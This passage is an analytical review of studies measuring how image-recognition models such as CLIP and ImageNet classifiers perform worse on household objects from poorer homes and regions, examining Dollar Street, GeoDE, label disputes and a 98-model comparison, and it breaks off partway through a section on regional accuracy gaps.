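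The models that the method rated highest were more accurate for all income groups by roughly the same proportion, so they gained more percentage points on richer homes. If accuracy rose by a fifth everywhere, for example, a score of 30% in poor homes would become 36% and a score of 60% in rich homes would become 72%, widening the income gap from 30 points to 36. The test pictures came from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month, which leaves out the entire poorest quarter of the 2022 experiment.

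Dollar Street shows goods in people's homes, often unwrapped or partly used. Recognising packaged goods in a shop is a different task, because the packages may have the same shape and differ only in their labels. A useful study would test a pretrained model on local products, fine-tune it and test it again. There is very little evidence of this kind for Africa, South Asia and Latin America.

*GondoCheck* (Brito, Silva and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with 91 smartphone photographs of supermarket shelves in Brazil. Its system finds each product on the shelf, extracts its features with a ResNet-152, and compares them with those of reference pictures of six dishwashing liquids. It labels the product as the closest match if the similarity is above a threshold. The paper reports 85.8% accuracy after fine-tuning only the last block of layers.

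That number includes many products that were easy to reject. Only 3,136 of the 13,141 products in the photographs were among the six liquids, so a system that never named any of them would be right about 76% of the time if every product counted equally. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a better guide. Averaged over classes, it was 0.77 out of 1. Most errors were liquids that the system missed or confused with a near-identical variant, and shiny packaging made some of them harder to identify.

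Brito and colleagues compared several ways of sharpening and matching the pictures, but did not report results for the same system without fine-tuning. Their results therefore show that a pretrained network can be adapted fairly well to Brazilian detergents, but not how badly it would have done without adaptation. It is also unclear what data they used for fine-tuning, since they write elsewhere in the paper that no model was trained directly on the shelf photographs.

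Bukhari, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *ARC*, photographed 100 local retail items in Lahore for an automatic checkout. The goods go under a webcam, where they are considerably easier to identify than on a crowded shelf. The researchers describe the accuracy as reasonable, but their aim was to replace barcode scanning, not to test whether a model trained on foreign pictures fails on Pakistani goods.

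Tests of systems already in use are rarer still. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 published external audits and assessments of AI systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over ten years. For comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone.

The count covers AI of every kind, and none of the published audits it describes concerns household goods. The three audits of commercial services in South Asia were all in India and tested face and voice recognition. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. The Eticas Foundation, which published their report, has an interest in the conclusion because its own work makes up much of the record and it argues for more funding of audits.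 The count also uses a strict definition that excludes broad academic tests like the one by DeVries and colleagues.

Anyone with an account can test a commercial image recognition service by sending it photographs of soap and recording the answers. Auditors of other systems can be refused access, as Amnesty International was when it tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records. Amnesty published its method instead.

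## Why household goods are misidentified

Some errors on Dollar Street may come from its labels rather than the models, as when the dataset labels a cooling pot a "refrigerator". Two projects re-annotated the pictures to find out why models misidentify the objects. One recorded how the pictures look, and the other recorded what people use the objects for.

### What the errors have in common

For *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards and colleagues took about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures whose classes have a match in ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet. They chose three prototypes for each class, usually the pictures that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 identified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators in Indonesia compared each picture with the prototypes for its class and marked which of 16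 factors set it apart. The factors included pose, colour, background, texture, darker lighting and occlusion (something blocking part of the object).

An ImageNet model is likely to be most confident about pictures that resemble ImageNet's, so the annotators were partly recording how each picture differs from those the model classifies well.

The team then measured the top-5 accuracy of several models. CLIP classified images using Dollar Street's own class names, while the others predicted ImageNet-21k classes, which the team matched to Dollar Street's.

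| Model | High income | Middle income | Low income | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32 version) | 92.6% | 83.4% | 66.9% | 25.7 points |
| SEER, pretrained without labels | 89.6% | 81.7% | 64.3% | 25.3 points |
| ViT | 88.3% | 79.9% | 61.3% | 27.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 28.1 points |
| BEiT | 64.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 13.2 points |

BEiT has the smallest gap only because it does so much worse on the richer homes. (The paper's opening chart gives CLIP 62% for low-income homes, but only 66.9% fits the 25.7-point gap in its text.)

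To see which factors go with errors, the team calculated an error ratio for each:

error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all pictures with the factor) ÷ share of all pictures with the factor

A ratio of 0 means that the factor is as common among the errors as elsewhere, and a ratio of 1 means that it is twice as common. These were the highest ratios for CLIP:

| Pictures | Factors most over-represented among errors |
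|---|---|
| All | texture 0.88, occlusion 0.76, smaller object 0.73 |
| Low income | texture 1.7, occlusion 1.2, darker lighting 0.9 |
| High income | smaller object 2.8 |
| Africa | texture 1.6, occlusion 0.9, darker lighting 0.8 |
| The Americas | smaller object 1.2, multiple objects 0.3 |
| Europe | smaller object 2.8, multiple objects 0.7 |

Texture is also the only factor whose frequency differs much between groups. The annotators ticked it for 10.2% of low-income pictures, 4.2% of middle-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones. By region, they ticked it for 7.8% of pictures from Africa and 2% of those from Europe.

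The numbers don't support the conclusion that texture explains most of the income gap. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 1.7 compares low-income errors with other low-income pictures or with pictures from all homes. If it compares them with low-income pictures, then 2.7 × 10.2%, or about 28%, of the low-income errors involve texture. If it compares them with all pictures, of which roughly 4.8% have the texture mark, the share is only 13%, not much above the 10.2% for low-income pictures in general. The second reading fits the paper's overall ratio of 0.88 much better.

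In that case, leaving out every low-income picture with a texture mark would lower CLIP's error rate for the group from 33% to about 32%. With the other comparison, the rate would fall to about 27%. Texture therefore accounts for roughly 1 to 6 of the 25.7 points, and even that assumes it caused the errors it appears with.

Gustafson and colleagues also tried a remedy by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with one that other researchers had trained to rely less on texture, both using the 1,000-class ImageNet. Overall accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0%. On pictures marked for texture, it rose from 25.2% to 29.3% for low-income homes, from 18.6% to 21.6% for Africa and from 24.4% to 25.0% for Asia.

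A gain of 4.1 points on a tenth of the low-income pictures adds only about 0.4 points for the whole group. The sample was also small. Only about half the classes had a match in the 1,000-class ImageNet, so the low-income result probably comes from 100 to 250 pictures, and a gain of 4.1 points would be 4 to 10 pictures. The paper gives no figure for high-income homes, so it does not show whether the gap between income groups shrank.

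The team found little evidence for two other possible causes. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. The number of ImageNet-21k training pictures per class correlated weakly with accuracy, between 0.10 and 0.22 depending on the model. This second result is less informative than it seems, because a class can have thousands of training pictures of sofas and none from a poor home.

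How much a class varies between rich and poor homes was a better predictor of lost accuracy. Roofs, ceilings and nappies differ a lot, while pens and phones hardly do. The quarter of classes that differed most between income groups lost about three times as much accuracy as the quarter that differed least.

### How well CLIP matches pictures to labels

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Joan Nwatu, Oana Ignat and Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan used CLIP to score how closely each Dollar Street picture matched its label, written as a phrase such as "This is a photo of a toilet".

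They also ran a search test. For a topic with 100 pictures, for example, they ranked the whole collection by its match with the topic's name and counted how many of the 100 came in the top 100. They call this share recall. Toilet paper was among the topics whose recall varied most with income:

| Monthly income | Average match score, all topics | Recall for toilet paper |
|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
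| $195–685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

The average scores differ little between income groups and stop rising at the third group. Two larger versions of CLIP showed the same pattern. But a small difference in score can determine which pictures reach the top of a ranking. Recall for toilets and wardrobes was above 80% in the richest group and below 15% in the poorest. Of the 199 topics with pictures from all four groups, 137 showed a similar trend.

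Over all topics, the search missed 86.5% of the pictures from the poorest quarter. A search ranks pictures against each other, so a picture of a clay stove may match the word "stove" fairly well and still be left out because a hundred pictures of fitted cookers match it better. The share missed is therefore not the share that CLIP would misname. In the accuracy test by Gustafson and colleagues, the same version of CLIP had the right answer among its top five for 66.9% of low-income pictures, though the classes and income groups were different.

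High scores can mislead too. CLIP did well on some pictures of people fetching water simply because a lake or puddle was visible.

In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024) searched with a multilingual model related to CLIP and added a country to the search text, for example "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon". When the text named poor countries, recall for the poorest homes rose by 9.7 points to 31.2%. Searches for "toilet" now found pit latrines, and searches for "toilet paper" found leaves. On its face, this suggests that such models recognise more in poor homes than the earlier results indicate.

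But recall for the richest homes fell by 22.5 points. The country name may simply have moved pictures of poor homes up every ranking. Adding a phrase such as "from a rich country" also raised recall for the poorest homes, by 2.9 points. Knowledge of what poor households own does not easily explain that gain. Translating the text into a local language lowered recall for the poorer homes in 35 of 39 countries.

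### Labels that describe a use

Dollar Street's "toilet paper" category includes pictures of leaves, grass, newspaper and water, so a low score for that category may be due as much to the label as to CLIP. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators could reject a picture's label, and did so for 2,476 pictures (18.1%). They suggested alternatives including "clay pots", "stick", "hand" and "leaf" for pictures labelled as refrigerators, toothbrushes or toilet paper.

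To check whether the Indonesian annotators were just unfamiliar with objects from elsewhere, the team showed the disputed pictures to a second group from several continents. (The group had 79 people in six countries according to the main text, but 44 in five according to the appendix.) People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from other regions, so local knowledge did not make the labels look more reasonable.

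Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in perception are not a significant problem in Dollar Street. That seems right, but the labels themselves could still be a significant problem. If about half the judgements on 18.1% of the pictures went against the label, a typical annotator would reject the labels on roughly 9% of the collection. The second group rejected the label "toilet paper" 88.4% of the time, "refrigerators" 83.5%, "toothbrushes" 79.3% and "sofas" 77.8%.

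Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, tried to solve this by describing what each object is for. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write a short description for each of 270 topics, so that "bed" became "an object that provides a place to sleep". To name the object in each picture, they used LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to write a caption, and GPT-4 to pick out the object in the caption that served the purpose. A picture labelled "bed" could then also have the name "straw mat". The researchers corrected 1,458 of these names by hand.

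Twenty-one people, three in each of seven countries, checked the descriptions. Each person judged whether the descriptions of 30 pictures fitted. They said yes 90% of the time, ranging from 87% in Nigeria to 97% in Romania. Any two raters agreed on most pictures, but raters who nearly always say yes will often agree by chance. A measure of agreement that corrects for this was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement.

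The raters did not check the names of the objects, which are the less reliable part of the project. According to the paper, the original label and the new name disagree in an average of 38.25% of cases, about twice the share of labels that Gustafson's annotators rejected. These disagreements were identified using GPT-4o. LLaVA processes images with a version of CLIP, so it may misname some of the same objects that CLIP does.

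The published atlas lists 288 objects under 46 functions and cites at least one source, mostly from ethnographic literature, for each pairing of object and function. ImageNet's 1,000-class list includes 8 of the atlas's 100 rarest objects. None of the seven collections the team checked includes "clay stove" or the charpai, a bed common in South Asia. Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, since most of the collections probably have a broader category that a clay stove would fit.

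The team then repeated the search test with CLIP, replacing each topic's name with its description. For each topic, they measured the difference in recall between the richer and poorer halves of the collection. The descriptions narrowed this gap by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model, they narrowed it by 11.

Overall recall fell as the gap narrowed, so recall must have dropped for richer homes, and part of the improvement comes from that drop. CLIP also tends to pick out the nouns in a sentence and miss how they relate to each other. A search for "an object that cleans dishes and utensils" returned cooking utensils, a hairbrush and a toothbrush.

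Combining the name and the description, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. CLIP's match scores no longer rose with income, and recall improved markedly for the poorer groups while dropping only slightly for the richer ones.

### A straw mat in Malawi

A picture in the atlas shows a straw mat in a Malawian home with an income of $39 a month. Its Dollar Street label is "bed". CLIP could plausibly label it "wall", since *Bridging the Digital Divide* lists walls in rich French homes among the closest visual matches, by CLIP's features, for beds in poor Malawian homes.

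Adding "straw mat" to the list of possible answers shows what went wrong. If CLIP still answers "wall", it has failed to recognise the object, and training on more pictures of sleeping mats should help. If it now answers "straw mat", it can recognise the object, and the benchmark was marking it wrong for not labelling the mat a bed.

Changing the label to "an object that provides a place to sleep" makes it fit the mat, but the model then has to infer that people sleep on the mat, which the photograph may not show. The search test also still scores results against the old Dollar Street categories, so it measures whether CLIP can find the mat from a description of a bed, not whether it can identify the object as a mat.

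The factor marks have a similar problem. An annotator comparing the mat with three prototype beds would probably tick texture or shape, and might also reject the label. If they ticked texture, CLIP's error would count as evidence that it handles texture poorly, even if the label caused the error.

This probably happened quite often. Toilet paper is the most disputed class, and its errors in low-income homes have ratios of 3.3 for texture and 2.7 for shape, which would be expected if many of the pictures show leaves. Sofas are the fourth most disputed class, and the texture ratio for African sofas is 7.2. Gustafson and colleagues do not report the ratios with the disputed pictures excluded.

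So the 1 to 6 points for texture cannot all be attributed to the model. The rest of the 25.7-point gap is not evidence that the labels are at fault either, since a model can misidentify an unfamiliar stove for reasons that none of the 16 factors captures.

The share due to labels is even less certain. The 2,476 disputed pictures would explain very little of the gap if they were spread evenly over rich and poor homes, but if they all came from low-income homes, they would make up roughly all the pictures from those homes. The actual split is surely in between, but the paper does not break the disputes down by income.

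The atlas gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Its paper does not state CLIP's original recall gap, but the multilingual model in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* had a gap of about 15 points between the richer and poorer halves. If CLIP's gap is similar, the 6-point reduction would be around 40% of it. That figure compares a median with an average and includes the losses for richer homes, so it does not measure the share of errors due to bad labels.

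Each explanation is clearly true of some pictures. The Nepalese soap was clearly labelled correctly, but all six systems that DeVries and colleagues tested misidentified it. A model should not call a leaf toilet paper, however much training it has had. For toilets, sofas and kitchens, which account for many of the largest gaps, we cannot tell from the published figures which explanation matters more.

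Dollar Street already contains most of the data needed to test how much wrong labels contribute to the gap in CLIP's accuracy between rich and poor homes. Researchers could take a few hundred pictures from each group, have local people correct the object names, and score CLIP against both the original labels and the corrected names. The gap that remained with the corrected names would be a fair estimate of how much comes from the model.

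## GeoDE: commissioned photographs from six regions

In 2022, for *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to take new photographs of named objects. The 61,940 pictures cover 40 kinds of object. The task was simpler than that of Dollar Street's photographers, who set out to record how families live, which is why a picture of leaves in Dollar Street can carry the label "toilet paper".

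### Why the team paid for pictures

Scraping pictures from websites with software costs far less than commissioning them. But scraped pictures come mostly from North America and Europe, and their owners have seldom agreed to the use or been paid for it. People also tend to upload pictures of things that look exciting rather than ordinary objects such as dustbins and light switches. Commissioning pictures let the team decide how many of each object came from each region.

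New pictures also make a more reliable test, because a test built from web pictures may include some that a large model was trained on, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the scraped training data to check. GeoDE's pictures were new at first, but they have been publicly available since January 2023, so this advantage has probably shrunk for newer models.

Scraping can still work for some purposes. In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) tried both scraping the web for pictures of South-East Asia and asking contributors for their own photographs. About 85% of the pictures that their software kept from the web were culturally relevant to the region, and scraping was cheaper and faster. They also found that image generators often got local traditions wrong. However, a culturally relevant picture, such as one of a famous temple, does not necessarily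 help a model to recognise household goods such as soap.

### Collecting the pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted objects that look different from region to region. They drew most of their candidates from tags on GeoYFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures from 62 countries, and used statistical checks to find tags whose pictures varied by region. In one check, they kept a tag if a simple model could predict the region from the picture more than half the time. They then removed animals such as gnus, which few workers could photograph, and merged related tags, so that temples, stupas, churches and mosques became "religious building".

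GeoDE's 40 classes are not a random sample of objects. Choosing objects whose appearance varies across regions should make regional gaps larger than usual. But workers in every region had to be able to find an example of each, which rules out local objects such as auto-rickshaws.

Appen, a company that recruits people online for data work, found the workers, paid them and checked the pictures by hand. Workers could send up to three photographs per task, each of a different example of the object. They were told to take new pictures in Appen's app, in good light, with a single unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the frame, and to avoid people and licence plates. Only 0.78% of the pictures contained identifiable information. The most common mistakes were photographing the wrong object and sending several pictures of the same example.

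Workers at first sent too few pictures of stoves because they disagreed about whether their own cooking appliances counted. The team then defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which includes a single gas ring but excludes stoves that burn wood or charcoal. The final dataset has 553 stove pictures from Africa, more than for any other class there except backyards.

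An early version of the paper gives a cost of $1.08 per picture. The published version gives $0.87, which fits its total of $54,000, not counting the researchers' time. At $0.87 each, a set of pictures as large as ImageNet's 1,000-class training set would cost about $1.1 million.

The price covers managers and checkers as well as photographers, and the paper does not state what a photographer earned. Pay varied by region, and the team relied on assurances that the pay was appropriate. There was no ethics review. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers who outsource data collection to a company lose detailed knowledge of how it recruits people and judges quality. Zhao had also worked on GeoDE.

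Collecting only the pictures that differ most from those in existing datasets would save money. *Annotations on a Budget* (Ignat, Bai and colleagues, 2024) combined GeoDE with Dollar Street and compared each object in each country with pictures of the same object from ImageNet and LAION, a large web collection. Only 422 of 1,501 object-country combinations were consistently different when measured with three vision-language models. Some of these were American, including medicine and spices, so a developer who used this list would not be collecting pictures only from the poorest countries.

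### Accuracy by region

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two models on GeoDE. The first, an ImageNet classifier, took its features from PASS, a set of 1.4 million unlabelled Flickr pictures. Only its final layer was trained on ImageNet, using 38,353 pictures of GeoDE's classes except "backyard" and "toothpaste", for which the team found no match. The second model, CLIP, classified GeoDE's pictures zero-shot from the names of all 40 classes. Since both models had suitable class names to choose from, gaps in ImageNet's 1,000-class label set cannot explain their errors.

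The picture counts below come from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, which has 15 pictures fewer than the original.

| Region | Main countries | Pictures | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, UK | 11,111 | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, UAE | 8,752 | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 9,643 | 68.6% | 84.4% |
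| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 10,551 | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 9,747 | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 12,121 | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The regional gap was 7.2 points for the ImageNet classifier and 7.1 for CLIP. CLIP was much more accurate in every region, but it still made 1.5 times as many errors on African pictures as on European ones.

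A small part of this gap comes from the mix of objects. Africa supplied more pictures of some difficult classes, such as houses (437 to Europe's 194) and dustbins (423 to 294). If the regional scores are averages over pictures, this mix would put Africa about 1 point behind Europe even if CLIP recognised each class equally well everywhere. That leaves about 6 points unexplained.

Income cannot be the whole explanation either. The ImageNet classifier did almost as badly on pictures from East Asia as on those from Africa, even though two-thirds of the East Asian pictures come from Japan, a high-income country.

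### Goods, houses and vehicles

CLIP's accuracy varied far more between classes than between regions:

| Type of object | CLIP's accuracy, all regions together |
|---|---|
| Household goods | dustbin 37%, medicine 54%, cleaning equipment 59%, spices 63%, stove 78%, hand soap 86%, cooking pot 95% |
| Buildings and surroundings | house 63%, fence 75%, storefront 89%, religious building 92% |
| Vehicles | truck 88%, bicycle 92%, boat 95%, car 96%, bus 97% |

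The dustbin score is probably too harsh, because "waste container" is also one of the classes and many people would accept it for a dustbin. The errors on houses are harder to excuse, because CLIP often labelled them "religious building", particularly in Asia. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that CLIP mistook medicine for hand soap or toothpaste.

Some of these averages hide large regional gaps. CLIP recognised 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa and 59% in South-East Asia. For stoves, it scored 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. Stoves with one or two burners came mainly from Africa and South-East Asia, so stoves do look different across regions. The fence result is less clear, because trees often appear in the same pictures and CLIP may have named the tree. The team tagged pictures with a lot of tree cover but did not report CLIP's accuracy on fences with those pictures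 excluded.

The paper gives no regional figures for vehicles, but averages of 96% and 97% for cars and buses leave little room for large regional gaps. GeoDE has no separate class for minibuses or auto-rickshaws, and some African pictures filed under "bicycle" show rickshaws.

### Testing whether region matters

Accuracy would vary a little between six groups of pictures even if region had no effect. To measure this variation, the team shuffled each class's pictures into six random groups, calculated CLIP's accuracy in each group, and repeated this 500 times. This gave a range that would contain 95% of group scores if region had no effect. In 31 of the 40 classes, CLIP's accuracy for at least one real region fell outside that range.

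If CLIP identified stoves with 78% accuracy in every region, its score on 191 random stove pictures would usually be within about 6 points of 78%. Its score on the 191 stove pictures from East Asia was 11 points below 78%.

With 40 classes, some will fall outside a 95% range by chance. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 40 gives about 0.001, which widens the range to 99.9%. After this correction, 21 classes still showed significant regional variation.

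The count of 21 classes is much more reliable than the count of 31. Each class has six regions, any of which could fall outside the range by chance. If the range describes a single region's score, chance alone would account for about 11 of the 31 classes, but well under one of the 21. However, 500 shuffles are too few to estimate the ends of a 99.9% range precisely. Shuffling also separates pictures taken by the same worker, which may resemble each other, so the ranges are probably somewhat too narrow. The number of affected classes is therefore uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain them all.

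### Training on GeoDE

The team then tested whether GeoDE could improve the ImageNet classifier. They replaced 29,820 of the ImageNet training pictures with GeoDE pictures, class by class, so the set stayed at 38,353 pictures and 78% of them came from GeoDE. They again trained only the final layer on the PASS features, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

The first seven rows below show accuracy on GeoDE photographs held back from training. The other rows come from slides by Ramaswamy and colleagues and cover 13 classes that Dollar Street shares with GeoDE.

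| Test pictures | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| GeoDE, East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| GeoDE, Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |
| GeoDE, South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 |
| GeoDE, West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 |
| GeoDE, average | 66.9% | 87.8% | 20.9 |
| Dollar Street, Africa | 45% | 55% | 10 |
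| Dollar Street, Americas | 64% | 74% | 10 |
| Dollar Street, Asia | 58% | 68% | 10 |
| Dollar Street, Europe | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| Dollar Street, overall | 60% | 69% | 9 |

The gains the paper reports as "20.9%" and "9.0%" are in percentage points. Relative to the starting score, the gain on GeoDE is 31%.

On GeoDE's test pictures, the regional gap halved from 7.2 points to 3.6. But accuracy on European pictures also rose by 20.1 points, so most of the improvement probably has little to do with how objects vary by region. The new training pictures resembled the test pictures in other ways, since workers had taken both with the same app and instructions. A simple model could distinguish GeoDE pictures from ImageNet pictures by their features 96% of the time.

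The team's random split of GeoDE may also have inflated the gain, because it could put one of a worker's three bags in the training set and another in the test set. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues avoided this problem on Dollar Street by splitting the pictures by family.

The Dollar Street result is better evidence, because other photographers took those pictures for another purpose. The gain on Dollar Street was twice as large in Africa, Asia and the Americas as in Europe, though the regional gap shrank only from 30 points to 25. If every class counts equally, the overall gain is about 7 points instead of 9.

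Light fixtures improved from 36% to 63%, hand soap from 49% to 65%, and cooking pots from 49% to 61%. Three classes got worse, with dustbins falling from 76% to 68%, stoves from 89% to 85%, and medicine from 80% to 78%. The decline for stoves may come from the definition given to workers, since Dollar Street's families do not all cook with gas or electricity.

To test whether local pictures help most, the team added GeoDE pictures to the training data from one region at a time. African pictures, for example, raised accuracy more in Africa than in Europe, and the gains had not levelled off at about 5,000 pictures per region, the most available. This supports collecting pictures locally, but accuracy in Africa also started lower, leaving more room to improve. A better comparison would train one model on African pictures and another on the same number of European ones, then test both on pictures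 from Africa.

All these results come from retraining only the last layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and found the same pattern with more noise, possibly because the model overfitted, learning details of the small training set that do not carry over to new pictures. Even 1,000 to 2,000 pictures per region improved performance, which is useful for developers with small budgets. At $0.87 each, those pictures would cost roughly $900 to $1,700 per region.

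### What one picture is worth

The team also compared how useful a GeoDE picture and a Dollar Street picture are for training. They used the 13 classes that the two datasets share, with 17,245 pictures from GeoDE and 4,788 from Dollar Street, and again trained only a final layer on PASS features.

The team trained a model on 250 Dollar Street pictures and tested it on the rest of Dollar Street. Matching its score took 3,000 GeoDE pictures, 12 times as many. In the reverse test, on GeoDE, a model trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street pictures scored lower than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures, despite having more than 19 times as many.

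Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that GeoDE pictures have a higher relative value than Dollar Street pictures. The two ratios support this, but each collection was far better than the other at preparing a model for its own kind of picture. GeoDE's uniform style may also make its target easy to reach with GeoDE pictures and hard with any others. A developer whose users will photograph cluttered kitchens in poor homes would probably get more from 250 Dollar Street pictures than from 250 GeoDE pictures.

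### Who and what the pictures leave out

Three or four countries supply nearly all the pictures for each region. Turkey supplies 75% of the West Asian pictures, and Nigeria supplies 47% of the African ones. GeoDE has only 16 pictures from Brazil. It has none from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, so it cannot be used to test how well a model works in South Asia.

Scores also differ between countries within a region. CLIP scored 75.4% on pictures from Nigeria, compared with an average of 79.4% for the African countries with enough test pictures. It scored 78.3% on Portugal, slightly below the figure for Africa as a whole, though GeoDE has only 139 Portuguese pictures.

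Every worker needed a smartphone, which excludes many of the households where models were least accurate on Dollar Street. The team did not record income, so nobody can use GeoDE to measure how accuracy differs between richer and poorer households. A model's score on GeoDE's Nigerian images measures its accuracy on photographs taken by Nigerians who own smartphones and take online work.

The instructions also excluded many of the things that make real photographs difficult, including poor light, clutter and partly hidden objects. ObjectNet, an earlier set of 50,000 pictures taken by paid workers, deliberately varied the background, rotation and viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet's makers reported that accuracy dropped by about 40–45% compared with ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that models did about 20–30% better when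 given only the object instead of the whole scene.

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) measured an average regional gap for ResNets of 5.0 points on GeoDE and 14.5 on Dollar Street. The gap is probably smaller on GeoDE partly because its pictures are clean. Clean pictures also leave newer models little room to improve on GeoDE. One model in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) misclassified only 4.8% of GeoDE but 47.4% of Dollar Street.

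## Ninety-eight models compared

Developers have long judged new image classifiers mainly by their ImageNet accuracy. Richards and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE to test whether those with better ImageNet scores were also better at recognizing objects in homes around the world. They posted their first results in July 2023, followed by a fuller account in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024).

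### The models and their label sets

Eighty of the 98 models classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 73 of those were trained only on ImageNet's standard training set. The other 18 are vision-language models, nearly all of them versions of CLIP, which classify images zero-shot. Many of the models are closely related (for example, 12 are ResNets, including eight variants of ResNet-50), so the study provides less independent evidence than 98 unrelated models would.

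The team scored the 80 classifiers on Dollar Street using a list published by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, which matches each topic to a single ImageNet class, often loosely. The list matches "medication" to "medicine cabinet", so a model that labels a packet of pills as a pill bottle is marked wrong.

For GeoDE, Richards and colleagues made their own, more permissive list of matching ImageNet classes. They count 17 classes as "car", including "taxicab" and even "railroad car". They count "barn", "boathouse" and "cliff dwelling" as "house" because ImageNet has no class for an ordinary house. The paper reports matches for 36 of GeoDE's 40 classes, but its table lists none for six, including "spices" and "toothbrush".

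The zero-shot models chose from the datasets' own class names, so CLIP could answer "home" for a picture of a home, while a ResNet had to answer "manufactured home". Any comparison between the two groups therefore reflects both the quality of the models and the difficulty of their label sets.

### Slower progress on Dollar Street

The first measure, the progress rate, compares improvement on a test with improvement on ImageNet:

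progress rate = rise in accuracy on the test ÷ rise in accuracy on ImageNet

The team estimated this rate by plotting each model's accuracy on the other test against its ImageNet accuracy and taking the slope of the best-fitting straight line. At a rate of 1, each extra point on ImageNet comes with one extra point on the other test. R² measures how closely the models' results fit the line, with 1 a perfect fit.

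| Test | Pictures | Progress rate | Net gain in points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | a newer test set for the same classes | 1.18 | 37.7 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings | 1.37 | 63.0 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | artworks and other depictions | 1.50 | 73.4 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual poses and places | 1.46 | 51.8 | 0.90 |
| Dollar Street | household objects | 0.53 | 18.9 | 0.93 |

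Models that did better on ImageNet quite consistently did better on Dollar Street too, but their Dollar Street scores improved slowly. The last three ImageNet-style tests, which researchers use to measure robustness to unfamiliar pictures, have an average improvement rate of 1.44. That is 2.7 times the Dollar Street rate, though the paper's headline figure is 2.5. (The paper's formula for this "progress gap" subtracts one rate from the other, which would give 0.91, but its table divides them.) The contrast is smaller for GeoDE, where the net gain was 33.5 points.

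Poor label matches probably lower the Dollar Street rate. If the accepted ImageNet name were wrong for half the pictures, better recognition would not raise accuracy on them. A model that improved by 1 point on the other half would then improve by only 0.5 points overall, and a true rate of 1.06 would appear as 0.53. The actual share of such pictures is unknown. Poor label matches do not affect the zero-shot models.

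ImageNet accuracy is also a poor way to compare ResNets with CLIP. The study's standard ResNet-50 scores 76.3% on ImageNet and the best CLIP model scores 76.2%. Yet the ResNet-50 averages about 30% on the robustness tests, while CLIP averages about 74% on the three in the table. Much of the progress on drawings and artworks must therefore come from something other than higher ImageNet accuracy, most likely CLIP's far more varied training pictures.

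Progress outside ImageNet has also been slow on some pictures other than those from poorer countries. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets, including pictures from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

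### Did the regional gap triple?

The second measure is the regional gap:

regional gap = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are a model's top-1 accuracies in any two regions, and "max" means the largest such difference. The team found that accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa on both datasets, so in practice the gap is Europe's accuracy minus Africa's.

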